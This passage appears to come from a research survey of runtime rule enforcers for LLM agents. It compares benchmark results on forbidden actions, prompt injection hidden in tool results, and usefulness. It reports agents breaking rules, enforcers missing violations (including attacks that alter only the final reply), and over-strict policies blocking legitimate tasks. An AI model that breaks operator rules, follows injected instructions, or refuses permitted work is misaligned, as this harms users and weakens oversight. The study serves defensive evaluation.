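SOPBench measures separately how often agents complete permitted tasks and how often they avoid forbidden ones. ContrAgent raised the avoidance rate from 32% to 98% and barely changed the completion rate. Using a second language model to judge each call also raised avoidance to 98%, but the agent then completed only 24% of the permitted tasks. On 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, ContrAgent's contracts caught only about 75%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rest to requirements that the contracts don't cover.

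Agent-C's reported compliance of 100% is what a checker that refuses every noncompliant call should achieve. The compliance rates without an enforcer are more informative. They were 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5, so even strong models broke the rules in a substantial share of cases.

AgentDojo tests a different danger, malicious instructions hidden in tool results. Palumbo and colleagues ran two policies on FORGE with GPT-4o as the agent, and all the agents also had the user's request repeated to them as a defense:

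| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| refuse consequential calls once untrusted content is in the context | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| check whether the user requested the action and where its target came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The enforcer is the same in both cases, so the difference in usefulness comes from the policy. The first policy is safe but blocks much of what users want. The second stops almost as many attacks and allows nearly twice as many tasks, but it still blocks a good part of the agent's legitimate work. Some attacks succeed because they only change the agent's final text reply, which the enforcer didn't check.

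Xiao and colleagues report that usefulness on AgentDojo fell much less, from 72.6% to 71.8%, while successful attacks fell from 47.7% to 11.1%. But they replayed recorded runs, so their test doesn't show what an agent would do after a refusal. The two groups' reductions also aren't directly comparable, because 47.7% of attacks succeeded against Xiao and colleagues' unprotected GPT-4o agent, compared with 25.2% against the other group's.

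In its main test, which also used recorded runs, VIGIL detected 69 of 72 violations and raised false alarms on 8 of 80 compliant runs. One missed violation happened inside a script that created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. One false alarm occurred because the translation turned a rule about *bulk* calendar changes into a rule about any calendar change. For 216 further runs with published skills, Li and colleagues replaced external command-line programs with stand-ins that only logged the calls. They confirmed 34 of the 44 alerts that VIGIL raised in these runs.

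Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. FORGE's median decision in the τ²-bench tests took less than a millisecond, and ContrAgent's took about 0.16 milliseconds on AgentDojo. VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per run, but 4.05 of those seconds were spent translating the rules, and a team could do that once and store the result.

The experiments provide much less evidence about environments that act on their own. In AgentDojo, the malicious text sits in a tool result and has no effect until the agent reads it. In the airline tasks, the simulated customer talks and sometimes lies, but the gates restrict only what the agent does to bookings. In describing these tasks and SOPBench, the papers mention no second agent that takes the last seat between the check and the booking, and no deadline that expires while the model is idle. A team that relies on rules about such events would have to add the events to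 its own tests, for instance by changing a record just after the enforcer approves a call, or by advancing the clock while the agent does nothing.
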